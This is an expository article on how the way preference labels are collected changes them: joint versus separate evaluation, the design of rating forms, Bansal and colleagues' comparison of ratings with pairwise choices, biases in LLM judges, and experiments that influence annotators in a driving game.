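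Hsee also produced a reversal by explaining what a rating meant. He presented 98 students with two televisions that had numerical ratings for picture clarity and warranty, and at first told them only that higher numbers were better. The television with the clearer picture received higher offers in both joint and separate evaluation, although the difference in separate evaluation was not significant. He then revealed that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months. The television with the longer warranty now received higher offers in separate evaluation, though again not significantly (p = 0.12), while the one with the clearer picture still received higher offers in joint evaluation. The reversal as a whole was significant. A rubric could cause the same kind of reversal if it defined one attribute carefully and left another vague.

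All these results involve some new information, which makes them harder to classify than a pure shift in weights. The sentence about distortion ratings explains how to read a number people already had, without adding any facts about either CD player. Similarly, a second dictionary gives people an example of how many entries another dictionary has, so the first dictionary's entry count gains weight even though the facts about that dictionary stay the same.

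### Where the effect should appear, and where it should not

Whether an attribute is hard to evaluate depends on who is judging. Hsee expected people in the ice cream business to value the larger serving more even when they saw it alone, because they know what 8 ounces is worth. By the same reasoning, a historian who scores an answer about the French Revolution needs a second answer for comparison less than a layperson does. Hsee and colleagues treat judging options together and judging them alone as ends of a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another may remember the earlier ones. An annotator on her two-hundredth response probably has a fair idea of what a typical one looks like. She may therefore lose less by scoring responses one at a time than the experiments on students who priced a single item suggest.

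The hypothesis also assumes that people know which direction is better and can see the values. With dictionaries, anyone can see that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000. But if one response says that a treaty was signed in 1648 and another says 1658, seeing them together only alerts the annotator to the disagreement. She still needs to know or look up the date. If both responses contain the same error, the comparison doesn't help. Joint evaluation should therefore add more weight to length and coverage, which people can compare by looking, than to factual accuracy, even though accuracy is also hard to judge alone.

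University teaching is a closer parallel than dictionaries. In the Dr Fox experiments, students gave higher ratings to polished lecturers who taught little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1984 explanation by Marsh, who suggested that students have a standard for expressiveness from earlier lectures but no equally clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that their ratings would reflect content better if they compared a high-content lecture with a low-content one. This was only a prediction, but the same explanation could apply to ratings of a fluent answer that leaves out half of what the user needed.

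Comparing options can also lead people to give weight to a difference that hardly matters. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work, gives the hypothetical example of a seller who advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colour combinations against a rival's 16.7 million, while saying little about a battery that lasts six hours instead of eight. Shoppers may believe more colours are better but never notice the difference at home. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says the experiments do not settle whether either way of judging options, together or alone, is reliable.

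Other explanations account for some of the reversals. In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to judge settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When people saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee explains this by arguing that $600 is hard to judge alone, while unequal treatment is easy to judge. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed that people feel they should take the larger payment but want equal treatment, and that separate evaluation leaves them freer to follow what they want. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could explain choices between money and fairness. But it is hard to say in advance whether people "want" a programmer with better grades or one with more experience, and the proposal doesn't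 explain why a sentence about distortion ratings removed the reversal for CD players.

The kind of answer people give can also affect which option they prefer, even when the options are shown together. In a 1997 experiment by Nowlis and Simonson, everyone saw several products together, and one group chose a product while another rated how likely they were to buy each one. The choosers favoured cheap products such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, and the raters favoured better brands such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling people the range of microwave prices did not reduce the difference. Choosing between two responses differs from scoring a single response in both mode (joint or separate) and scale (choice or rating), so either could cause a gap between the resulting labels. Asking annotators to score two responses on the same screen would keep the joint mode and change only the scale.

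Later studies support the reversal's separate-evaluation result more consistently than its joint-evaluation result. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's experiments with gifts, ice cream and dinnerware, and in all three, people who saw only one option again valued the lesser one more highly. However, participants who saw both dinnerware sets did not significantly prefer the larger one. This fits the original data, where people valued the larger set only $2.33 more in joint evaluation but $9.44 less in separate evaluation. Parrish and Sandgren (2023) found that children aged three to nine sometimes preferred a small group of attractive items to a larger group of less attractive ones even when they saw both. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that a third option changes the reversal, so results for pairs may not apply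 to annotators who rank four or five responses at once.

The underlying insensitivity appears even when preferences don't reverse. In one survey, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. *General Evaluability Theory* extends the idea to such cases and to people's mistakes in predicting how sensitive they or others will be to a difference. Rubric designers might make such mistakes because they usually have several responses in front of them and may overestimate how much an annotator will notice in one.

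### Four boxes for style and one for accuracy

The choice of attributes on a rating form can also change how much weight annotators give each one. For example, annotators might score each response from 1 to 10 on four aspects of style (tone, clarity, layout and conciseness) but give only one score for accuracy. The experiments on students and shoppers did not use a form like this, so applying their results to it is an inference.

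The evaluability hypothesis predicts that a separate box for accuracy will not by itself give accuracy much influence. An annotator can judge tone and layout by reading the response, but without the relevant knowledge she may give most responses a middling accuracy score, so correct and incorrect responses would score about the same. Describing what accuracy scores of 3 and 8 look like should help if she can check for the errors described. Describing scores only for the four aspects of style would make style count for more, as in the television experiment.

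Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) studied how people compare two options when only some attributes are known for both. They asked people to predict which of two students would earn higher college grades. Each student had two test scores. One was from a test both students had taken, such as English skill, and the other was from a test only that student had taken, such as quantitative ability for one and need for achievement for the other. A test influenced the predictions more when both students had taken it than when only one had. Most participants said afterwards that they had not meant to give the common test more weight and had not noticed doing so.

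This is a change in the weight of information that people already had, probably because they could compare two English scores directly, whereas comparing quantitative ability with need for achievement meant first working out what each was worth. Having four boxes for style would not necessarily make the form favour style, because annotators fill in all five boxes for every response, but the effect should appear if some accuracy scores are missing. For example, an annotator might be able to check only one of two responses against a source. If she then chooses between them with both forms in view, she can compare four pairs of style scores but has only one accuracy score. The prediction is that style will gain weight and the verified response will get too little credit for being right.

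Work by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) bears more directly on the number of boxes. They studied decision analysis, where people assign weights to their objectives before comparing options. When they split one objective into several more detailed ones, people gave the parts more total weight than they gave the objective as a single item. The split described the same objective in more detail, so it mainly affected the weights. It could also have added information if the more detailed list reminded people of considerations they had overlooked.

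The number of boxes on a rating form can change which response scores higher through arithmetic alone, apart from any psychological effect on the annotator. Suppose response A gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for each aspect of style, while response B gets 5 for accuracy and 7 for each aspect of style. With one box for style, the averages are 6.5 for A and 6.0 for B. With four boxes for style, they are 5.6 for A and 6.6 for B. The order changes even though the annotator's opinion doesn't, because style now makes up 80% of the average. Developers can avoid this by averaging the style scores first and then combining the result with accuracy.

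That correction does not help if the annotator fills in the boxes but also gives the overall score herself. If the splitting effect holds here, style will count for more in that score when she answers four questions about it than when she answers one. With these numbers, B scores higher than A once style has more than 60% of the weight, so if style had 50% with one box, an increase of just over ten percentage points would change the label. Developers could test for this by randomly giving annotators one style box or four and comparing their overall scores for the same responses. The effect might be smaller than in decision analysis, because people who assign weights to a list of objectives have to divide their attention among the items explicitly, while an annotator can ignore the boxes when she gives her overall score.

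Russo (1977) studied how supermarkets display unit prices, such as the price per ounce, which let shoppers compare packages of different sizes. These prices were usually on separate shelf tags, so a shopper had to walk along the shelf and remember them. When Russo put the unit prices for a product in a single list, without changing the number of attributes or their definitions, shoppers bought more of the cheaper options. The list made the prices easier to use for shoppers who had already read the tags, and gave new information to those who had never looked at them. The purchases alone don't show how many shoppers were in each group, but either way, price had more influence when it was easier to compare.

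On the form, annotators can see the four aspects of style in the response itself, but they may have to open several links to find evidence about its accuracy. Russo's result suggests that listing each response's claims beside the relevant source passages would lead annotators to give accuracy more weight, even if every passage was already one click away. The list's order and completeness would also matter. If it included only the claims that were easy to check, annotators might give those more weight than the claims that mattered most to the user.

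## Scoring one response versus comparing two

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores and pairwise choices for the same language-model responses and reported that the two disagree about 60% of the time. The paper's tables show that most of these disagreements are cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so they support a weaker conclusion than that most preference labels would change if developers switched formats.

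### How the experiment worked

Alpaca-7B, a small model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. One group of annotators scored one response at a time from 1 to 7. Another group saw two responses to the same instruction and chose "Response A", "Response B" or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment.

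Four people judged each item, which gave 4,000 scores for 1,000 responses and 2,000 choices for 500 pairs. All 26 annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen scored single responses and the other 13 compared pairs, so any difference between the formats' results could also come from differences between these two small groups.

Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into choices to make the two formats comparable. They combined three annotators' scores for each response and counted the response with the higher combined score as preferred. In the paper's worked examples, the combined score is the average rounded to a whole number, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 become a 4. Rounding can turn a gap of a third of a point into a full point, or hide a gap of two thirds. For the direct comparisons, they combined three annotators' votes.

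They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, give 24,600 scores and compare 46,500 pairs. They showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed with the order.

### What the 60 percent contains

| Result for a pair | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
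| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The disagreement is therefore 59.4% for people and 58.0% for the model (the paper's introduction swaps these two figures). Only the last row contains preference reversals in the usual sense. Among people, three quarters of the disagreements involved a tie.

A tie means something different in each format. People tied 41% of pairs when scoring responses one at a time and 31% when choosing between two. The choosers had a tie button, with an instruction to use it sparingly, while the scorers could not see when they were creating a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt did not offer a tie when it compared responses, so the 47% of its comparisons counted as ties are all cases where its verdict flipped when the order of the responses changed. Those flips reflect position bias or instability and have little to do with finding two responses equally good.

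The two formats agree more often when ties are left out. Both produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs labeled by humans, and the winners differed in about a third of those. With ties included, Bansal and colleagues found that the formats agreed on 41% of pairs, only modestly above the 33% expected from two sets of random labels with the same shares of ties and winners.

### How much of it is a change in weights

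Annotators also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking a fourth person's choice against the majority of the other three. With full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. The same rule applied to the table above gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. So scores agreed with choices about as well as one annotator's choices agreed with those of other annotators. Both figures are only about 7 points above the 56% that random labels in the table's proportions would get.

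The match between these figures doesn't prove that format had no effect. Combining three people's judgments removes some of the noise, so two panels of three should agree more often than one person and a panel would. That difference could hide a modest effect of format. To detect it, the researchers would have needed a second panel to repeat the task in each format.

Random mistakes alone could produce even the reversals. Suppose one response in each pair is better, and labellers pick it 78% of the time in each format, with independent mistakes. The two formats would then favour opposite responses in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or 34%, of pairs, which is the share in the human data. Error rates of this size are not unusual. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) cites earlier work at OpenAI in which labellers comparing summaries agreed with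 one another 72% of the time. In the pilot study itself, six trained annotators agreed less after the interface and task changed, with kappa falling from 0.59 to 0.46 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Both tasks involved comparing summaries, so agreement can fall considerably without a switch from comparisons to scores.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the inconsistent pairs were closer in quality. Scores differed by 1.28 points on average when the two formats produced opposite winners, compared with 1.58 when they produced the same one. Either explanation fits this result, because a small error or a small change in weights can easily reverse the winner of a close pair.

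In the betting experiments, the reversals were informative because they ran overwhelmingly in one direction. The table can't show a direction because "Response 1" and "Response 2" are arbitrary names. If someone had rated every response for accuracy and detail beforehand, the researchers could have checked whether the reversals mostly favoured the more accurate response in choices and the more detailed one in scores. Without those ratings, we can't tell how many of the 14% of pairs with opposite winners came from error and how many from changed weights. Changed weights may also explain some of the ties, but rounding and the wording of the button affect those too.

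Another experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing responses together. Annotators again scored each response from 1 to 7, and the only change from the original scoring task was that they saw two responses at once. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses. That may be right, but they don't report how many of these disagreements involved ties, or how often the implied preferences would change if annotators simply repeated the separate scoring.

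### The claim about density and accuracy

The abstract says that people "would rate denser responses higher while preferring accuracy during pairwise judgments" for a particular comparison. The researchers didn't measure density and accuracy, so this isn't direct evidence that people weigh those qualities differently when scoring than when choosing. The claim is based on explanations of a line or two, which three annotators per task wrote for their scores or choices on 50 instructions with two responses each. Again, different people did the scoring and the choosing.

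The paper prints three examples where the formats disagree, and two of them show the opposite pattern. In one, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used each of two names only once. The choosers preferred a long response that broke nearly all of these rules, and one of them called the shorter response boring. The scorers gave the long response a 2 and the short one a 4, and listed the broken rules. Bansal and colleagues comment that the choosers liked the long response for its density and the scorers penalised it.

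Another example asked what the video game series Age of Empires is and supplied a passage about it. All three people who compared the responses preferred the one with more information. The people who scored the responses gave that one a 4 and the other a 5, and complained that the first copied the passage and stopped mid-sentence. The third example concerns two questions about a historical battle, and the explanations hardly mention detail.

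The paper does report response length, a rough stand-in for density. In the comparisons, the responses people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Scored responses averaged between 45 and 50 words at every score from 2 to 7, with no upward trend. These averages give no sign that annotators favoured longer responses in either format, although a short response can still be dense.

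The psychological theories of prominence and evaluability can each fit both the abstract's version and the two printed examples, depending on which attribute someone calls important or hard to judge, so neither theory explains either pattern. Prominence fits the abstract's version if accuracy is the attribute people care about most, because it predicts that accuracy will then count for more in choices. Evaluability predicts the same if accuracy is hard to judge in a single response. Evaluability also fits the printed examples if people can't tell whether a response has enough detail until they see another with more. Prominence could also fit them if annotators care more about richness than about following the rules.

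For a fair test, researchers would need to settle those questions before collecting the labels. They could ask a separate group which attribute matters more, and check whether scores for accuracy spread out once people know what good and bad responses look like. They could then compare separate scores, joint scores and choices. If evaluability is the cause, joint scores should resemble choices, because people see both responses when they score jointly and when they choose. Joint scores should stay closer to separate scores if choosing changes the labels by encouraging qualitative thinking. Bansal and colleagues had all three kinds of label but compared the joint scores only with the separate ones.

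### Why an evaluation favours its own format

Bansal and colleagues next tested whether the label format affects the final model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. Annotators compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win.

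When people judged by comparing two responses, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Responses selected by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people judged by scoring instead, responses selected by the model trained on scores improved on a random response by 5.0 percentage points, and those selected by the model trained on comparisons improved on it by 4.3.

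With 553 instructions, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the 0.7-point difference under human scoring could easily be chance. The human results could arise because the comparisons trained a better reward model and the scoring evaluation was not sensitive enough to detect the improvement. Frequent ties pull all win rates towards 50% and shrink the gaps between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluations are harder to explain this way, because which reward model ranks higher depends on the format.

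| Setup, evaluated by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Evaluation format | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, using RoBERTa as the reward model | Scores | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| | Comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| The same, with scores first converted into choices | Scores | 46% | 42.0% |
| | Comparisons | 45% | 47.3% |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses | Scores | 44.0% | 43.0% |
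| | Comparisons | 42.0% | 43.3% |

RoBERTa is a smaller and older language model. The two reward models had originally learned by different methods, one by predicting a number and the other by predicting a winner. The second setup removed this difference. After the conversion both learned from choices, and each still did better in its own format. The differences after fine-tuning are about one point and could be due to chance.

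We would expect this advantage if the two formats lead evaluators to weight accuracy and detail differently. Suppose the best two of the 64 responses are the accurate answer and the detailed answer from the earlier example. A reward model trained on labels from the format that favours accuracy will score the accurate answer higher, and one trained on labels from the other format will score the detailed answer higher. Evaluators will then prefer the answer chosen by the model trained on their own format. Picking the best of 64 makes this effect larger because it selects the response with the most of whatever the format favours.

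This can happen even if raters weigh attributes the same way in both formats. Any habit that appears in only one format could cause it, such as favoring responses that look good beside a weaker one. GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied both the training labels and these evaluations, so a reward model could gain by learning GPT-3.5-Turbo's quirks. In either case, a developer who trains on comparisons and then reports a higher win rate in comparisons has shown that the model improved by that measure, but not that users reading a single answer would notice the improvement.

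### Later studies with human judges

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and its percentages describe one set of responses from 2023. The best later study with people concerns translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in all three formats, which removes the main weakness of the earlier design. In the first, the translators marked the errors in a single translation, and the researchers computed a score from their number and severity. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only rated which of two translations was better, on a five-point scale.

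| Formats compared | What changes | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in one translation; errors in two side by side | Evaluation mode | 63.5% |
| Errors in two side by side; choice | Kind of answer | 62.8% |
| Errors in one translation; choice | Both | 55.4% |

Labels disagreed on roughly 37% of pairs when only one thing changed, either showing the translations together or asking for a different kind of answer, and on about 45% when both changed. These figures count ties and, like the 2023 results, have no baseline for how often labels disagree when the same format is repeated. Ties were rarer when people saw one translation at a time (about 7%) than when they chose between two (16% to 19%), the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues found. A score built from individual errors can take many more values than a seven-point scale, so how often scores tie depends on the scale as well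 as on whether people see one text or two.

Song and colleagues also found that annotators working on Chinese–English translation marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two versions. Part of the increase came from errors they had earlier classed as terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that annotators hadn't marked at all in the single view. English–German showed no such increase. The Chinese–English result agrees with the claim that comparison favours accuracy, but it is explained more simply by annotators noticing more errors than by their giving accuracy more weight. Experience may also have helped, because the annotators did the single view in 2023 and the other formats in 2024.

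The format made little difference to which translation system ranked higher. All three formats put the systems in the same order in all five Chinese–English pairs and in four of the five English–German pairs, and the one exception was not statistically significant. Disagreements over individual texts can largely average out when comparing systems, but a reward model learns from the individual labels.

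Human labels can be unstable even when the format stays the same. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that human judges' verdicts on complex tasks changed for 33% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator routinely gave scores at least 15 points apart to similar prompts and responses. Neither study estimates the noise in the 2023 labels, but both are reasons to doubt that format explains all of the 60%.

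### What AI judges do

Developers now often use language models in place of human annotators, and these judges are far cheaper to test. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response a judge had rejected in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone. The rewriting changed the preferred response in about 35% of pairwise judgments but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

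Scores might change little under such manipulations only because they are insensitive to everything. On responses of equal quality, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judgments tied only 2% to 7%. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a test with a correct answer, using formatting instructions that a program could check. When they made the non-compliant response more assertive, pairwise judges picked the compliant one much less often, especially if the other response had broken only one or two of the three instructions. The accuracy of separate scores barely changed. For these judges, comparing responses gave more weight to style at the expense of the quality they had been told to judge, which is the opposite of the claim about humans in the 2023 abstract.

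Scoring each response separately also has problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that some judges gave even rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10, and that at least one score in five differed from the score the judge gave that response most often. According to a literature review in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), responses written to fool a judge succeed more easily when the judge scores each response separately. On software tasks, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that pairwise verdicts were unreliable, but that the accuracy of the judging methods followed a similar trend in both formats.

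Like people, model judges are least consistent when two responses are close. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models whose average scores for paired responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Both still picked winners when they had to choose, and on many questions with almost no score difference, the winner changed between repeated runs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise found that inconsistent verdicts came mostly from close pairs. These verdicts were a poor guide to how well a judge's overall ranking matched human judgments, and a small model with far more contradictory verdicts did not rank texts significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano.

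## Showing a computed quantity beside each option, and changing the question

Bansal and colleagues could not tell which qualities had affected their labels, because nobody had scored the responses for accuracy or density beforehand. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a simple driving game, where researchers can calculate every relevant quality of an option. The researchers taught participants how the game is scored, then varied the numbers displayed beside the options, the training people received, or the wording of the question. They kept the scoring the same within each comparison so they could test whether these changes led people to use the same scores differently.

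### Two ways to judge a route

The player drives a delivery van around a grid of streets. Moving onto white road loses 1 point and moving onto brick loses 2. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock takes 1 away. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep takes 50 away, and either one ends the game. Coins stay where they are, but a coin can at most offset the points lost on a stretch of road. After some practice, participants see pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and choose between them.

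They might judge a path by its partial return, which is the reward the van collects along it. Most research on learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people do this. Or they might judge it by its regret, which is how many points the path loses compared with the best possible decisions. Calculating regret requires the value of a position, meaning the highest score the player can still earn from there. If $R$ is the partial return, and $V_{\text{start}}$ and $V_{\text{end}}$ are the values of the positions where the path begins and ends, then in a game without chance

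$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}).$$

The sum in brackets is the best final score someone can still reach after taking the path. If the path contains no mistakes, the sum equals the value at the start, so regret is zero.

For example, suppose the van is on a plain white road, five moves from the destination. At best, it loses 1 on each of the next four moves and then collects 50, so its position is worth 46. One path takes it three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3, and ends two moves away, at a position worth 49. Another path takes it three moves in the opposite direction, over one coin and then two plain cells. The total is −2, but the van then has to come back the same way, so its final position is worth 44.

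| Path | Value at start | Reward collected | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | 46 | −3 | 49 | 0 |
| Away from it, over a coin | 46 | −2 | 44 | 4 |

The path away from the destination has the higher partial return, and the path towards it has the lower regret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people follow partial return, a one-point advantage means that 73% of them should choose the path with the coin. If they follow regret, a four-point advantage means that 98% should choose the path towards the destination. A developer who assumes that people follow partial return when they follow regret would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from their choices.

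### The weights behind people's choices

Both rules are weighted sums of the same three numbers: the value at the start, the reward collected and the value at the end. Partial return has the weights (0, 1, 0). Regret, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, has the weights (−1, 1, 1). As with choice and matching, only the ratios of the weights affect which option ranks higher. If both paths start in the same place, the value at the start cancels, and the two rules differ only in whether they count the value of where the van ends up.

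In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) estimated these weights from choices people made without seeing any calculated quantities. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, then removed 58 who did poorly on questions about the game and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, which makes it easier to estimate the weights separately.

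The average fitted weights were about −0.18 for the value at the start, 0.34 for the reward collected and 0.32 for the value at the end, or −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94 when rescaled so that the largest is 1. People gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward it had collected, so they were considering what could happen after the path ended. They gave the starting position about half the weight that regret requires. For the two paths in the example, the fitted weights predict that 78% of people would choose the path towards the destination.

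Regret therefore describes these choices better than partial return, but neither describes them very well. The average loss was 0.573 with regret and 0.620 with partial return, compared with 0.693 for guessing. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the labels people chose of 56% with regret and 54% with partial return. Letting all three weights vary raised the probability only to 58%. Much of people's behavior in the game reflected error, disagreement or some consideration that none of these formulas includes.

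### What happened when the task changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to get people to follow each rule more closely. The table gives the share of labels that matched the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret. Each cell lists the control group first and the group the researchers tried to influence second.

| Change to the task | People per group | Labels matching partial return | Labels matching regret |
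|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use it, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people in one game, collect labels in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Reword the question in a game with chance | 10 | not tested | 65.9% → 61.2% |

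They also tested whether the labels became more probable under the intended formula, after scaling the rewards to fit each set of labels as well as possible. This test accounts for how decisive a choice should be, as well as which path should win. The two measures gave mostly consistent results. The largest changes came from showing people the quantity and from training them to use partial return.

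### Displaying the quantity

In the display experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, labelled "score", with the points that made it up. Another 43 saw the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after the path, and the difference between the two, which is the regret and was labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the paths. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody was told to use the numbers. All three groups had seen scores and opportunity costs during practice, so the control group was familiar with both.

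Agreement rose by 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret. Both changes were significant (p < 0.01), but their exact size is uncertain because the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. Pairs in which one path ended the game early made up 46% of the labels in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If such pairs are easy to predict, the influenced groups would have matched the formulas more often than the control group even without the display.

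The different mixtures cannot explain the whole change. Suppose the accuracies cover all the pairs and the formulas predicted every early-ending pair correctly in every group. The control group's results would then imply accuracies on the remaining pairs of about 35% for partial return and 44% for regret. Applying these figures to the influenced groups' mixtures gives overall accuracies of 65% and 67%, well below the 75% and 76% the researchers observed. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the display or from differences between the people in the groups. Random assignment makes large differences between people less likely, but the researchers also removed participants who failed comprehension checks. A data-management error destroyed the records of those removals, so nobody knows how many people each group lost.

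The display also made the labels more useful for learning. The researchers had a learning algorithm infer the game's rewards from the labels, using either the partial-return formula or the regret formula. They then calculated the best way to drive under the inferred rewards and scored that driving under the real ones. They called the result near-optimal if its score was at least 90% of the way from the score of random driving to the best possible score.

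When the algorithm assumed partial return, labels from people who had seen the partial return produced near-optimal driving more often than the control labels did at every dataset size except the largest, where the two did equally well. The pattern for regret was similar. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these differences from curves, without a statistical test. The result makes sense because the algorithm infers rewards from choices, and does so better when people choose in the way it assumes. But displaying these quantities requires knowing the real rewards, which a developer who needs to learn them does not yet know, so the researchers call this experiment a proof of concept.

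### Training people to use a rule

A developer could train annotators without knowing the rewards for the task they will label. In the next experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, saw a worked example of using it to choose, and practised on pairs with feedback. They also read what to avoid: the partial-return group, for example, read that they should not choose a path because it looked likely to lead to a higher score later. Ten people per group then labelled 50 pairs each, and all groups covered the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem with the mixtures.

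Training increased agreement with partial return by 22 points and with regret by 7, and both changes were significant. The increase for regret was smaller partly because people already followed it fairly closely. But each group also answered a different question. The partial-return group said which path had the highest "score so far", the regret group said which had the highest "biggest possible final score", and the control group said which they preferred. The trained participants were reporting the result of a calculation, so the experiment shows that people can apply a rule, which is less surprising than a change in their preferences.

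The annotators' opinions of the rules support this reading. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the partial-return group rated their rule 4.2 on average, and the regret group rated theirs 6.3. The partial-return group therefore produced many labels using a rule they only partly accepted. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a weight of roughly zero for the van's final position, even though the annotators may still have thought it mattered.

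Following the assumed rule more closely did not always lead to a better learned reward. Labels from the regret group produced near-optimal driving more often than the control labels, but labels from the partial-return group did comparatively poorly. The partial-return formula explains why. Suppose someone adds 2 points to every ordinary move, so that driving on white road earns 1 point instead of costing 1. If both paths have three moves, each total rises by 6 and the difference between them stays the same. But the best strategy is now never to arrive, because the van can keep earning points forever. Labels based on partial return can't be used to tell the two sets of rewards apart unless some pairs contain paths of different lengths.

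Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early and the other did not end. Near-optimal driving became more common for every group when the algorithm assumed partial return. This supports the explanation, but the researchers generated the extra labels from the real rewards, so the labels were free of human error as well as fixing the problem with path lengths.

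A further experiment tested whether the training carries over by teaching people a rule in the delivery game, then having them label paths in a spaceship game with different scores. Agreement with partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, but agreement with regret did not change. Participants in the regret group found it harder to stay focused and rated their ability to calculate the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the partial-return group. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired people out, which is plausible because regret requires planning the rest of the route. The learned rewards improved for both groups, even though the regret group's labels were no closer to the regret formula than the control group's. The regret group's improvement must therefore have another cause, which could be chance, since each group had only ten people.

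### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is the easiest change to make and the most relevant to ordinary labelling. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. The researchers proposed candidate wordings and voted among themselves to choose these. Each group had nine people because the researchers could not find a tenth for the regret group who passed the comprehension test soon enough to be sure the participant pool had not changed.

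The question about immediate outcomes significantly raised agreement with partial return, by about 10 points. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.685 for the change in fit to regret), and agreement with regret fell by about a point. Asking about immediate outcomes excludes where the van ends up, which people would otherwise consider. Asking about good decisions may add little when people already think of a good path as one that leads somewhere useful. The van's later prospects still influenced the labels in all three groups, including the group asked about immediate outcomes.

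The learned rewards improved with both wordings. As with the spaceship game, the regret wording did not clearly change the labels, so the improvement in rewards is weak evidence that the wording helped.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Once chance is involved, a good decision can end badly and a bad one can end well. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a mistake even if the ticket wins. Regret measures a decision by its odds, whereas change in expected return also includes luck, because it compares the player's prospects before and after the path. In the delivery game without tunnels, the two quantities are identical.

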